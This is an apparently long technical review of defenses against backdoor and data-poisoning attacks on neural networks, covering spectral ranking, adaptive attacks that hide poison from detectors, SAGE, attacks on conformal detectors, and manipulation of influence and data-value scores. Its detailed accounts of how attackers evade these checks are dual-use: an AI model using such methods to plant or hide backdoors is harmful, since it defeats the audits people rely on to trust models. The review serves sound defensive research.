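In the two-dimensional example, a shift of 6 standard deviations put almost all of the 125 poisoned examples among the top 188. If the attacker reduces the shift to 1 standard deviation, the extra variance that reveals the group falls from 0.88 to 0.024, barely more than the roughly 0.02 by which the measured variance of 5,000 Gaussian values varies by chance. Even a defender who knew the clean covariance exactly and picked the right axis would find only about 17 of the 125 in the top 188, compared with about 5 in a random draw of 188.

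### The test on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues used a 20-layer network and 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran every attack against four defenses that depend on separation: SPECTRE, the PCA ranking of Tran and colleagues, activation clustering and SCAn. Activation clustering splits the representations of each class into two groups and removes a group if it makes up less than 35% of the class. SCAn flags classes that seem to contain two populations.

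The researchers averaged three runs per setting. Random flips and crops of the training images can change how well these defenses work, so the researchers tested each defense with and without them and reported the better result for the defense. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Success, no defense | Removed by PCA | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after PCA | Success after SPECTRE |
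|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Blended picture | 89.0 | 53.8 | 96.4 | 58.6 | 5.7 |
| Trigger varies by image (ISSBA) | 95.3 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trigger varies by image (Dynamic) | 97.5 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 72.4 | 7.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 40.8 | 1.6 |
| Works on one source class | 96.5 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive, blended picture | 76.5 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
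| Adaptive, patches | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removes 225 images here, all from the class it ranks as most suspicious. Removing 225 images at random from the attacker's class would have caught about seven poisoned images. SPECTRE caught about ten in the blended attack and none in the patch attack. In the patch attack, it may have searched the wrong class or ranked the images in the right class badly, and the elimination rate doesn't show which. PCA found slightly more, but it removes 225 images from every class and so discarded 4.5% of the clean data. Activation clustering and SCAn found nothing in either adaptive attack.

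The small number of poisoned images does not explain the failure. When an ordinary blended attack used only 50, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and attack success fell to 8.7%. The patches do not explain it either, because SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images when the attacker used the same patches without the concealment. The adaptive attackers altered more images than the 150 counted in the elimination rate, so the researchers also tested the ordinary attacks with 300 altered images. SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poisoned ones.

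The assumption that the two groups would be well separated failed in the adaptive attacks. The silhouette score measures separation by comparing how close each example is to its own group and to the other group, and it is higher when the groups are further apart. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 in the ordinary attacks but was 0.11 and 0.09 in the adaptive ones.

### What concealment cost the attacker

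Concealment weakened the blended attack even without a defense. The adaptive version succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the plain version. Qi and colleagues also varied the strength of the concealment. At the weakest setting, the undefended attack still succeeded 89.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images and reduced the success rate to 9.1%. At the strongest setting, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images, but the undefended attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time. Concealment weakened the patch attack much less. In a separate comparison, that attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with concealment and 100% without it.

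Concealment also became less effective when the number of poisoned images reached 1,000, or 2% of the training set. The researchers argue that with so many examples the trigger becomes statistically prominent, and the network learns a strong signal for it anyway. Tran and colleagues' lemma is consistent with this. However, this limit does little to help a defender, because 150 images were enough for both attacks.

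When the researchers fitted a linear boundary with full knowledge of which examples were poisoned, the poisoned and clean examples lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks but did not coincide. A defender who knew a few poisoned examples might therefore still find the rest. The paper leaves open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the two groups indistinguishable.

Results on other data and networks mostly agree. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in two ordinary attacks and none in the adaptive ones. It also removed none on CIFAR-10 with two other network designs, although PCA found more than half of the poisoned images with one of those designs. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, SPECTRE missed every poisoned image in both adaptive attacks, but it did the same in three of the four ordinary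 attacks, so these misses are not evidence that the adaptive attacks concealed the poison. PCA flagged 43.0% and 74.4% of the poisoned images in the two adaptive attacks on GTSRB, along with 18 to 25% of the clean images.

The attacks were designed to evade only one family of defenses. One method outside that family fine-tunes a copy of the network on trusted clean data and trains the original to imitate the copy. This reduced the success rates of the two adaptive attacks to 9.5% and 19.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points, to 81%. Another method tries to reconstruct the trigger and then train the network to ignore it. This cut the patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the blended attack's at 72.4%.

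### Failures that nobody planned

Separation can also fail when the attacker does not plan for a spectral defense. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* was designed to deceive people who look at the images, but it also defeated the PCA ranking in eight of the ten pairs of classes. Poisoned images made up more than a tenth of the class, a larger share than in most tests, which should have helped the defense.

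This result partly reflects how the victim trained the network. The victim took a pretrained network, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer on the poisoned data. The representations therefore could not change in response to the trigger, and Tran and colleagues attribute their method's success to that change. Many people adapt pretrained models this way, so the case matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

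Clean-label attacks have also improved since 2021. Han and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own method. After SPECTRE was applied, three variants of a recent clean-label backdoor that poisons 10% of one class still worked on 56 to 90% of triggered images. SPECTRE did better against Narcissus, another clean-label attack, cutting its success rate from 91.2% to 12.4%. All four attacks were fixed, so an attacker may not need to study SPECTRE to get past it.

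### The 2025 review of defense evaluation

Adaptive tests did not become routine after 2022. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defenses and found that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of them. Their own experiments ran 15 defenses with default settings against five common attacks, on three datasets and four network designs. None of these attacks was tailored to the defense being tested. They name the blended attack from the 2022 study as one that hides in the representation, but did not include it in their experiments.

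The PCA ranking still did badly. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, average attack success after the defense was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Abad and colleagues conclude that the method often preserves accuracy but does not stop the attack.

The higher poisoning rates are an unfair test, however. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training set and gives every poisoned image the same wrong label, that class will contain 500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. At 5%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones by five to one. A method that looks for an unusual minority cannot be expected to work at these rates. Even at 0.5%, a third of the class would be poisoned. The review is better evidence that default settings work poorly when reused on other datasets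 than that the ranking fails under the conditions it was built for.

Chance variation between runs adds more uncertainty. When the reviewers repeated one CIFAR-100 setting ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defenses. Many published comparisons in this field use only one run or a few.

### Looking for clean examples instead

One response to the failure of separation is to search for a small set of clean examples instead of the poisoned ones. Other defenses can then use the clean set as a reference. Meta-Sift, by Zeng and colleagues, takes this approach. It assumes that a network trained only on clean examples makes large errors on poisoned ones, and it searches for a subset of the data that produces such a network. By default it selects 1,000 examples.

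In Abad and colleagues' experiments, Meta-Sift was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Attack success was at most 1%, and accuracy was roughly 66 to 80%, depending on the network. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, accuracy after Meta-Sift was about 12%, even with unpoisoned data. Attack success there rose from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest.

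One procedure seems unlikely to have produced both results. A subset of 1,000 images contains ten per class for CIFAR-100 and one per class for ImageNet. Ten images per class could plausibly give 12% accuracy, but no network reaches 66% on ImageNet after training from scratch on one image per class. The reported ImageNet accuracies are close to those of standard pretrained versions of the four networks, so these networks may have started from pretrained weights and then learned very little from either clean or poisoned images. If so, the near-zero attack success is weak evidence of how well Meta-Sift selects clean data.

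Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. On CIFAR-10, these included an average of 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned images, compared with 10 expected from a random draw. That is a poor result for an inspection ranking, but Meta-Sift was designed to put safe examples at the top of its list, and it can identify 1,000 of them without ranking the poisoned images last.

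### Making poisoned examples reveal themselves

Spectral methods rely on a gap between poisoned and clean examples appearing during normal training, while active methods change the training to force the two to behave differently. Four of the five researchers behind the 2022 adaptive attacks helped develop one active method, confusion training.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data together with clean examples that have been given random wrong labels. The wrong labels disrupt the usual connection between a picture's content and its label, so the network fails to fit the clean examples in the suspect data. It still fits the poisoned examples because the connection between the trigger and the target label survives. The defender then flags the suspect examples whose labels the network can still predict. This method relies on the trigger remaining easy to learn after everything else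 has become hard, rather than on the poisoned examples forming a separate cluster.

Han and colleagues found that confusion training cut Narcissus from 91.2% to 9.9%. On the three variants of the newer clean-label attack it left 57 to 81%, only slightly better than SPECTRE overall. These attackers had not planned for confusion training either, so the figures do not show how well it would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

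### SAGE and the value of two known poisons

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, starts from a few examples that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10 the standard set has 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. SAGE compares every other training image with these. A network trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not touched, converts each image to a vector, and the score of image i is

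score(i) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

where j runs over the 22 checked images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The setting τ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5, meaning that the two known poisons carry at least as much weight as the twenty clean images together.

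The two poisons together start with a tenth of the total clean weight, so they can outweigh the clean data only if the image is clearly more similar to them. If similarity is the same within each group, the required difference in similarity is ln(10)/τ. The paper lists two values of τ for what appears to be the same configuration. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, the required difference is 0.18 with τ = 13.0 and 0.65 with τ = 3.5.

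The main tests used triggerless attacks, which make the trained network misclassify one particular test image without changing that image. Across nine combinations of attack and strength on CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the training set, and 35 to 51% of those removed were clean. Its ranking was far better than any other in the comparison. A nearest-neighbor method that checks whether an image's label matches the labels of its neighbors found 19 to 219 of the poisoned images.

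The effect on attack success is harder to interpret. SAGE kept success at or below 5%, but each figure comes from 20 trials, so 5% is one success. Against the weakest version of one attack, the nearest-neighbor method found only 19 of 500 poisoned images, yet success still fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy in these tests also dropped from about 95% to between 88 and 91% after every defense, whether it removed 0.4% of the data or 40%. A difference in training between defended and undefended networks could explain this, and might also explain part of the drop in attack success. The elimination figures are sounder evidence because they do not depend on retraining.

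SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. It also did less well against the four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, which still worked on 13 to 46% of triggered images, down from about 90%.

Someone also has to find the known poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake must check about 200 random images to find two. Inspectors who miss 86% of such poisons, as the professional annotators did, would have to check more than 1,400. When the researchers drew the clean images at random instead of evenly from the classes, SAGE needed about five known poisons to do as well, and it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images by mistake. They did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean images is poisoned.

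Nobody has yet reported a test of SAGE against an adaptive attacker. Han and colleagues discuss such an attacker but leave the experiment to future work. They point out that the attacker lacks the comparison network's weights and cannot know which images the expert will check, but they claim no protection against someone who does know those images. They also describe a weakness that secrecy does not address. SAGE assumes that poisoned examples resemble one another, and an attacker could make them more varied, though each would then be somewhat weaker. The 2022 attacks show that this loss can be small, since hiding barely weakened the patch attack.

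### Why a statistical guarantee can lapse

Some detectors have a proven limit on their errors. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a limit holds against attackers, using a method that flags unusual items while limiting false alarms.

The detector sets aside a calibration set of items known to be normal. It gives every item a score, higher for stranger ones, and converts the score of each new item into a p-value:

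p = (1 + number of calibration items with a higher score) / (1 + number of calibration items)

A small p-value means that almost no normal item looks as strange as the one being tested. The proof requires the normal items to be exchangeable, that is, shuffling the calibration items with the new normal ones must leave their joint distribution unchanged. A new normal item is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration items, so it gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

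Given these p-values for m items and a target rate α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged items that are really normal, at or below α.

Once an attacker alters an item, it is no longer exchangeable with the calibration items, because the attacker chose its score. Zhang and colleagues set α at 10% and gave the detector 1,000 new items, 900 of them normal, from each of four real datasets, including credit card transactions and network connections. The false discovery rate was 1 to 8% before the attack and 45 to 70% after attackers altered 200 items. The attackers had seen only which items the detector flagged, not its training data or scoring model. An adjusted version of a related detector, built to give a stronger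 guarantee, failed in much the same way.

The guarantee does not vanish all at once. If a of the m₀ normal items are altered and the detector flags R items in total, the researchers prove for an attacker with full information that

false discovery rate ≤ α(m₀ − a)/m + a · E[1/R]

where E denotes an average. The first term covers the unaltered items, which remain exchangeable and keep their protection. The other assumes the worst for the altered ones, that every one of them becomes a false alarm. With 10 altered items and 110 flagged, the bound is about 18%, and the measured rate stayed between 7 and 10%. With 200 altered and 300 flagged, it is about 74%.

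This attack fills the list with harmless items but does not remove dangerous ones. The detector found as many true outliers as before, and often more. But if 65% of a list is false alarms, a person with time to inspect 188 items will inspect about 122 false alarms and may never reach the item that matters.

The result is also relevant to SAGE. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study raised the false discovery rate to between 50 and 67% even when they used a neural network to plan against a detector built on a different kind of model. An attacker who lacks the weights of SAGE's comparison network could similarly train a substitute on CIFAR-100, which is public. It is unknown how well poisons designed for the substitute would evade the original.

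Attackers in the conformal study also could not change the training or calibration data, an advantage that a defender searching a poisoned training set may not have. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on the calibration set to future work. They expect these attacks to be more powerful in some settings, because changing the calibration set alters the reference for every item at once.

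## Can rankings by influence or data value be made hard to manipulate?

The rankings described so far score a training example by how unusual its representation is. Influence and data value instead measure how the example affected the trained model, so an auditor can start from a bad output and trace it back to the data behind it. Attackers can manipulate these scores too. Researchers designed most of the remedies to handle random variation between training runs, and they have tested only some of them against attackers.

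### The influence of a training example

An influence score estimates how the model's loss on a test example t, a measure of how wrong its answer is, would change if a training example z counted slightly more in training. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, use the standard formula:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Giving z more weight moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and they move furthest where the training loss curves least. Multiplying by ∇L(t) converts this movement into a change in the loss on t. The score is negative if z helped the model with t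 and positive if z hurt it.

The formula assumes that training has reached the only minimum of a strictly convex loss. Logistic regression can satisfy this assumption, but deep networks do not, so their influence scores are rougher estimates.

### The Shapley value of a training example

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For training data, the winnings are a utility U(S), usually the test accuracy of a model trained on the subset S. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, define the value of example i among n examples as

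Shapley(i) = (1/n) Σₖ Aₖ(i), for k = 1 to n

where Aₖ(i) is the average of U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) over all subsets S that contain k − 1 of the other examples. In other words, add the examples one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much the accuracy changes when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. An exact calculation needs a trained model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice people estimate it from a sample.

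Sorting by either score gives a list to inspect. To explain one bad output, an auditor uses it as t and reads the training examples that did most to produce it. To look for bad data in general, the auditor adds up each example's influence over a test set, or computes Shapley values, and inspects the most harmful examples first. Wang and Jia's search for wrong labels, for example, flags the lowest-valued tenth of the data.

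The general search is poorly suited to finding backdoors. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so the poisoned examples may not have a low value. Tracing a backdoor requires a triggered input to use as t, and an auditor usually doesn't have one.

### When the attacker trains the model

Yadav and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only the training of the model and cannot tamper with the training data, the test set or the scoring program. The attacker delivers a model with nearly the same test accuracy as an honestly trained one but different influence scores.

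The researchers trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, using three image collections. They picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one, in a separate attack, to first place in the ranking. When they let accuracy fall by at most 3%, they succeeded for 64% of the images on CIFAR-10, 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet and 74% on Caltech-101. Without that limit, the rates rose to 90%, 94% and 85%, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6%. Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never brought it to first place.

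The attack violates the assumption that models with similar accuracy have similar influential examples. A second attack, without changing the model's accuracy, changed the scores enough to widen a fairness gap in a later model by up to 16%.

Yadav and colleagues prove that for any k, some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression model can place in the top k. An auditor can't conclude from this that a particular dataset contains such an example. Images that already ranked near the top or bottom were the easiest to move, because their scores change most when the parameters change.

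The study also suggests that whoever computes the scores cannot always falsify them undetected. For logistic regression, correctly computed scores for many test examples form a matrix whose rank cannot exceed the number of input features, and invented scores would generally exceed this limit. An auditor who can submit test examples could therefore detect the fraud without seeing the training data. The check requires the scores themselves and would not work on an ordering alone.

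Yadav and colleagues suggest two defenses against their own attack but test neither. One is a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The other is to check whether the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. An auditor with the training data could do this by testing whether the gradients average to zero.

### When the attacker supplies data

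*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker less control. The attacker is one of many suppliers who repeatedly deliver data to a developer. It can make only small changes to real examples and cannot change their labels. It also cannot see the other suppliers' data, the validation examples, the model's weights or the scores. However, the attack relies on most of the training data staying the same from one round to the next.

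The study tested two versions of this attacker: one that knows the data distribution and the training algorithm, and one that can only query the previous model for its predictions. Both try to get their examples into the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each validation example, because the developer pays for those. In the image tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied 100 of the 11,000 training examples. One of the scores, TRAK, approximates influence in a way that works on large networks.

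| Data and model | Score | Share of places before | After, knowing the distribution | After, only querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Digits, small network | Shapley | 1.52% and 1.12% | 4.35% | 2.18% |
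| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | Not tested | 0.92% |

The Shapley row has two starting shares because the two attacks used different amounts of data. Random changes of the same size barely moved the MNIST shares, but they raised the CIFAR-10 share from 0.95% to 1.25%, so noise alone could account for over a third of the querying attacker's gain on that dataset.

These attacks break the assumption that a high score reflects a useful contribution. Unusual examples tend to get high scores whether or not they are useful, and an attacker can make ordinary examples unusual in ways that people hardly notice.

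The attack matters less for inspection than for payment. Even in the attacker's best case, about 93 of the 100 places went to other suppliers' examples, so an inspector reading the top of the list would have seen mostly honest results. An attacker has more to gain when people inspect the low-value end, because raising an example's score moves it away from that end. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many examples escape inspection this way, and their main experiments include no defense.

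*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single client in federated learning could similarly raise its measured contribution, consistently across datasets and scoring methods. This did not reduce the shared model's accuracy, and defenses that check the shape of clients' updates did not detect it. The client controlled only its own training and saw only the shared model that every client receives.

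### Data Banzhaf and noisy accuracy

Data values can be unreliable even without an attacker. Training a network twice on the same data gives two different accuracies, and the difference can exceed the contribution of a single example. Wang and Jia computed values for 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the simpler leave-one-out score, which is the change in accuracy when one example is removed. With correlations this low, the ranking from one run is almost no help in predicting the ranking from another.

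Their remedy is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory:

Banzhaf(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)], summed over all subsets S without i

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Under the Shapley value, each of the few very small or very large subsets therefore counts heavily, and an error in one of them can change the ranking. In an experiment with 20 images, using the Banzhaf value raised the correlation between runs to 0.856.

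Wang and Jia measure this stability with a safety margin. Consider two examples A and B such that, for subsets of every size, adding A gives on average at least τ more accuracy than adding B. The safety margin is the smallest error in the utilities that could reverse the order of some such pair. The size of the error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ subsets. The margins are

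- leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ(n − 1) / √(Σₖ 1/C(n−2, k−1)), for k = 1 to n − 1
- Banzhaf: τ · 2ⁿᐟ²⁻¹

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. No other value that averages such contributions with weights depending only on subset size has a larger margin than Banzhaf. With 20 examples, the Shapley margin is about 13τ and the Banzhaf margin 512τ. Spread evenly over all the subsets, the Banzhaf margin allows an error of τ/2 in each one, however many examples there are.

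The two values always rank three training examples the same way, so the smallest case in which their rankings can differ has four: A, B, C and D. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.02 in every comparison, but a lucky training run overstates the accuracy of the model trained on B alone by 0.07.

| Other examples in the subset | True advantage of A | Measured advantage of A | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
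|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −0.05 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C and D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Weighted total** | 0.02 | | −0.0033 | +0.0025 |

The Shapley value now ranks B above A, while the Banzhaf value keeps the right order. The result depends on where the error falls. If the run had instead overstated the performance of the model trained on B and C by 0.09, Banzhaf would have reversed the order and Shapley would not. The margin describes the worst case, in which a single error of 0.06 can reverse the Shapley order, but reversing the Banzhaf order takes an error of 0.08.

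A stable ranking can still be a poor guide for inspection. When Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of the training data in each of 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10%, the Banzhaf value had the best detection score on six of them. On CIFAR-10 its score was 0.22, against 0.15 for Shapley and about 0.10 for random selection. Since the number of examples flagged roughly equals the number mislabeled, inspectors using the Banzhaf ranking there would have found about a fifth of the wrong labels.

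### Why the safety margin does not stop an attacker

Wang and Jia observe that a worst-case margin also covers deliberate errors in the accuracy scores, but their experiments include only random errors. The margin compares measured accuracy with true accuracy for the same data, so the theorem does not cover a supplier who alters the data, which changes the true accuracy too.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) tested the Banzhaf value against an attacker who knew the formula. Three clients trained a model together on 11 or 12 blocks of data, then retrained it on subsets so that the server could compute each block's value. The attack required one client to control what data it used in this retraining. In three kinds of federated learning, that client raised its own Banzhaf value by 348%, 81% and 262%, and its Shapley value by 139%, 106% and 210%.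 The Banzhaf value has the larger safety margin, but it did worse in two of the three cases. A client can change the accuracy of every subset that includes its data, and together these changes can exceed any margin for small errors.

The attack also changed which data ranked highest. When the server kept only the two highest-ranked blocks in the first setting, the attack reduced the resulting model's accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5% under Shapley and from 87.6% to 85.0% under Banzhaf. Banzhaf lost less accuracy than Shapley with two blocks, but more with four.

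Zheng and colleagues propose a replacement, Truth-Shapley. It computes a Shapley value for each client using only combinations of complete client datasets, then divides that value among the client's blocks. Reporting false data for part of a dataset no longer helps, because results from partial datasets do not affect the client's total. Truth-Shapley guarantees that honest reporting maximizes the client's expected value and minimizes the expected total of the others, given the client's beliefs about what the other clients will report. The proof assumes that each client believes its full dataset is the best it could report for the model's accuracy.

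In the experiments, the same attack changed Truth-Shapley by 0.0% in all three settings. This adversarial result is narrow because honest reporting only means using the same data for valuation as for training. A client who poisoned its data before training and then reported it faithfully would count as honest. The theory also assumes that the client wants a higher value, but someone planting a backdoor may not care about the payment.

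### Averaging over independently trained models

Averaging reduces training noise without changing the definition of the score. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for influence. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, give its formula for a single model:

TRAK(t, z) = φ(t)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. Q replaces the Hessian and is the average of φφᵀ over the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The full method trains several models independently and averages their scores. If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging over M models divides the standard deviation of the error by √M.

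The same averaging gives no protection against an error that all the models share. Suppose example A truly scores 0.02 above B, and the difference varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. One model ranks the pair in the wrong order about 25% of the time, and an average of ten models does so about 2% of the time. If an attacker alters the data so that A's score falls by 0.03 in every model, averaging makes the wrong order more likely, raising its probability from 63% with one model to 85% with ten.

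Averaging could help in a different way against an attacker who trains the model. If the defender trains ten new models on the supplied data and averages their scores, the attacker no longer controls the weights used to compute them. But the scores then describe the defender's models, which may lack whatever the attacker put into the delivered model.

Wang and colleagues inflated TRAK scores in all three of their TRAK settings, but did not compare averages over a few models with averages over many. No adaptive test appears to have isolated the effect of averaging, so averaging can be treated only as protection against training noise.

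### What certified attribution guarantees

Li and colleagues replace each example's single influence score with an interval meant to hold under any limited change to the training data. They measure the change by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one dataset into another. If the permitted distance is ε, the interval for convex models is the influence score plus or minus ε times a sensitivity constant, up to an error of order ε². They also prove that this interval contains the example's leave-one-out influence if ε is large enough to cover the removal of one example and small enough for the ε² terms to be negligible.

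For neural networks, they use TRAK scores and measure distances after whitening the gradients with Q. The interval is

TRAK(t, z) ± ε · 2 √SI(t) · √SI(z) · R, where SI(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(x)

SI is an example's self-influence, the squared length of its whitened gradient, and R is the largest √SI in the training set. The method certifies the order of two training examples when their intervals do not overlap. It certified 68.7% of pairs on CIFAR-10, while the same analysis with ordinary distances certified none. The text does not give the ε used for this result.

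The formula limits how large ε can be. Two scores can differ by at most √SI(t) times the sum of the two training examples' √SI, so their intervals must overlap once ε reaches 1/(2R). The reported sensitivity of about 1.01 million implies that R is at least 70, so ε must be below roughly 0.007. With 50,000 training images, the total permitted movement is about 350 units. An attacker who altered 250 images could move each by only 1.4 units on average, while some examples lie 70 or more units from the origin.

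Three further conditions weaken the guarantee. The sensitivity bound comes from a first-order approximation, and its R covers only positions within the range of the existing training data, but an attacker might add examples outside it. The algorithm also caps SI(t) for very unusual test inputs. Li and colleagues call the cap conservative, but a smaller SI(t) makes the interval narrower, so the bound may fail for the inputs an auditor most needs to explain. Finally, they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, so altered data could not change the representation, whereas they could in a network trained from scratch.

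Self-influence also works on its own as a ranking for inspection. After Li and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, the 20% of images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabeled ones, so nearly half of the inspected images would have been mislabeled. These wrong labels resembled accidental errors, and Li and colleagues did not test either the ranking or the certified intervals against an attacker. Self-influence closely resembles a vector's length after ordinary whitening, and in SPECTRE's tests length was an unreliable score even after robust whitening.

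## Can rankings of neurons and learned features be protected?

An auditor who receives a model without its training data cannot rank the training examples, but can still rank the model's neurons and learned features. Several scores identify the neurons that carry an ordinary backdoor, but most of these scores fail when the model's trainer has anticipated their use. Rankings of learned features have another problem, because retraining the tool that finds the features produces a substantially different list.

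### Low activation on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, rank neurons by how little they respond to ordinary data. The defender runs N clean inputs through the network and averages each neuron's output:

score(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ hₖ(xᵢ)

where hₖ(xᵢ) is the output of neuron k on input i. The defender then prunes (removes) neurons from the last convolutional layer, lowest score first, until accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount. The score assumes that a backdoor uses the network's spare capacity, in neurons that stay silent until the trigger appears.

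Liu and colleagues tested this on three networks. Pruning until accuracy had dropped by about 4% cut attack success from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digit recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

The same order would work badly for a human inspector. The first neurons on the list respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and attack success collapsed only after pruning removed 68 to 82% of the layer. In the speech network, that is at least 174 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

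### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that do damage when someone changes their weights slightly. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, a perturbed neuron outputs

max(0, (1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

where w is its weight vector, b its bias and h the output of the previous layer. The defender searches for the values of δ and ξ, each between −ε and ε, that most increase the network's loss on clean data. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under this treatment, and most of the errors were the attacker's label, although no input contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron is silent on clean inputs, but a suitable change to its weight and bias can switch it on.

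To turn this into a ranking, the method gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and chooses all the masks together to minimize

α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

Here L is the loss on clean data, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's mask value, and the maximum is over the permitted perturbations. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second penalizes neurons that can raise the loss when perturbed. The defender prunes the neurons with the smallest mask values. An 18-layer ResNet has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks.

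On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The score assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that a small change can activate, and that the network can work without those neurons.

### How strongly a channel can amplify its input

A convolutional network applies each of its filters across the whole image, and the output of one filter is called a channel. For pruning, researchers treat each channel as one neuron. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can overturn a prediction only if some channel reacts very strongly to a small change in the input. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. Computing it exactly is hard, so they use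 an upper bound:

score(k) = ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) ⋯ σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ contains the weights of channel k in layer l, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which an earlier layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so within a layer the ranking depends only on the channel's own weights. The defender prunes every channel that scores more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean.

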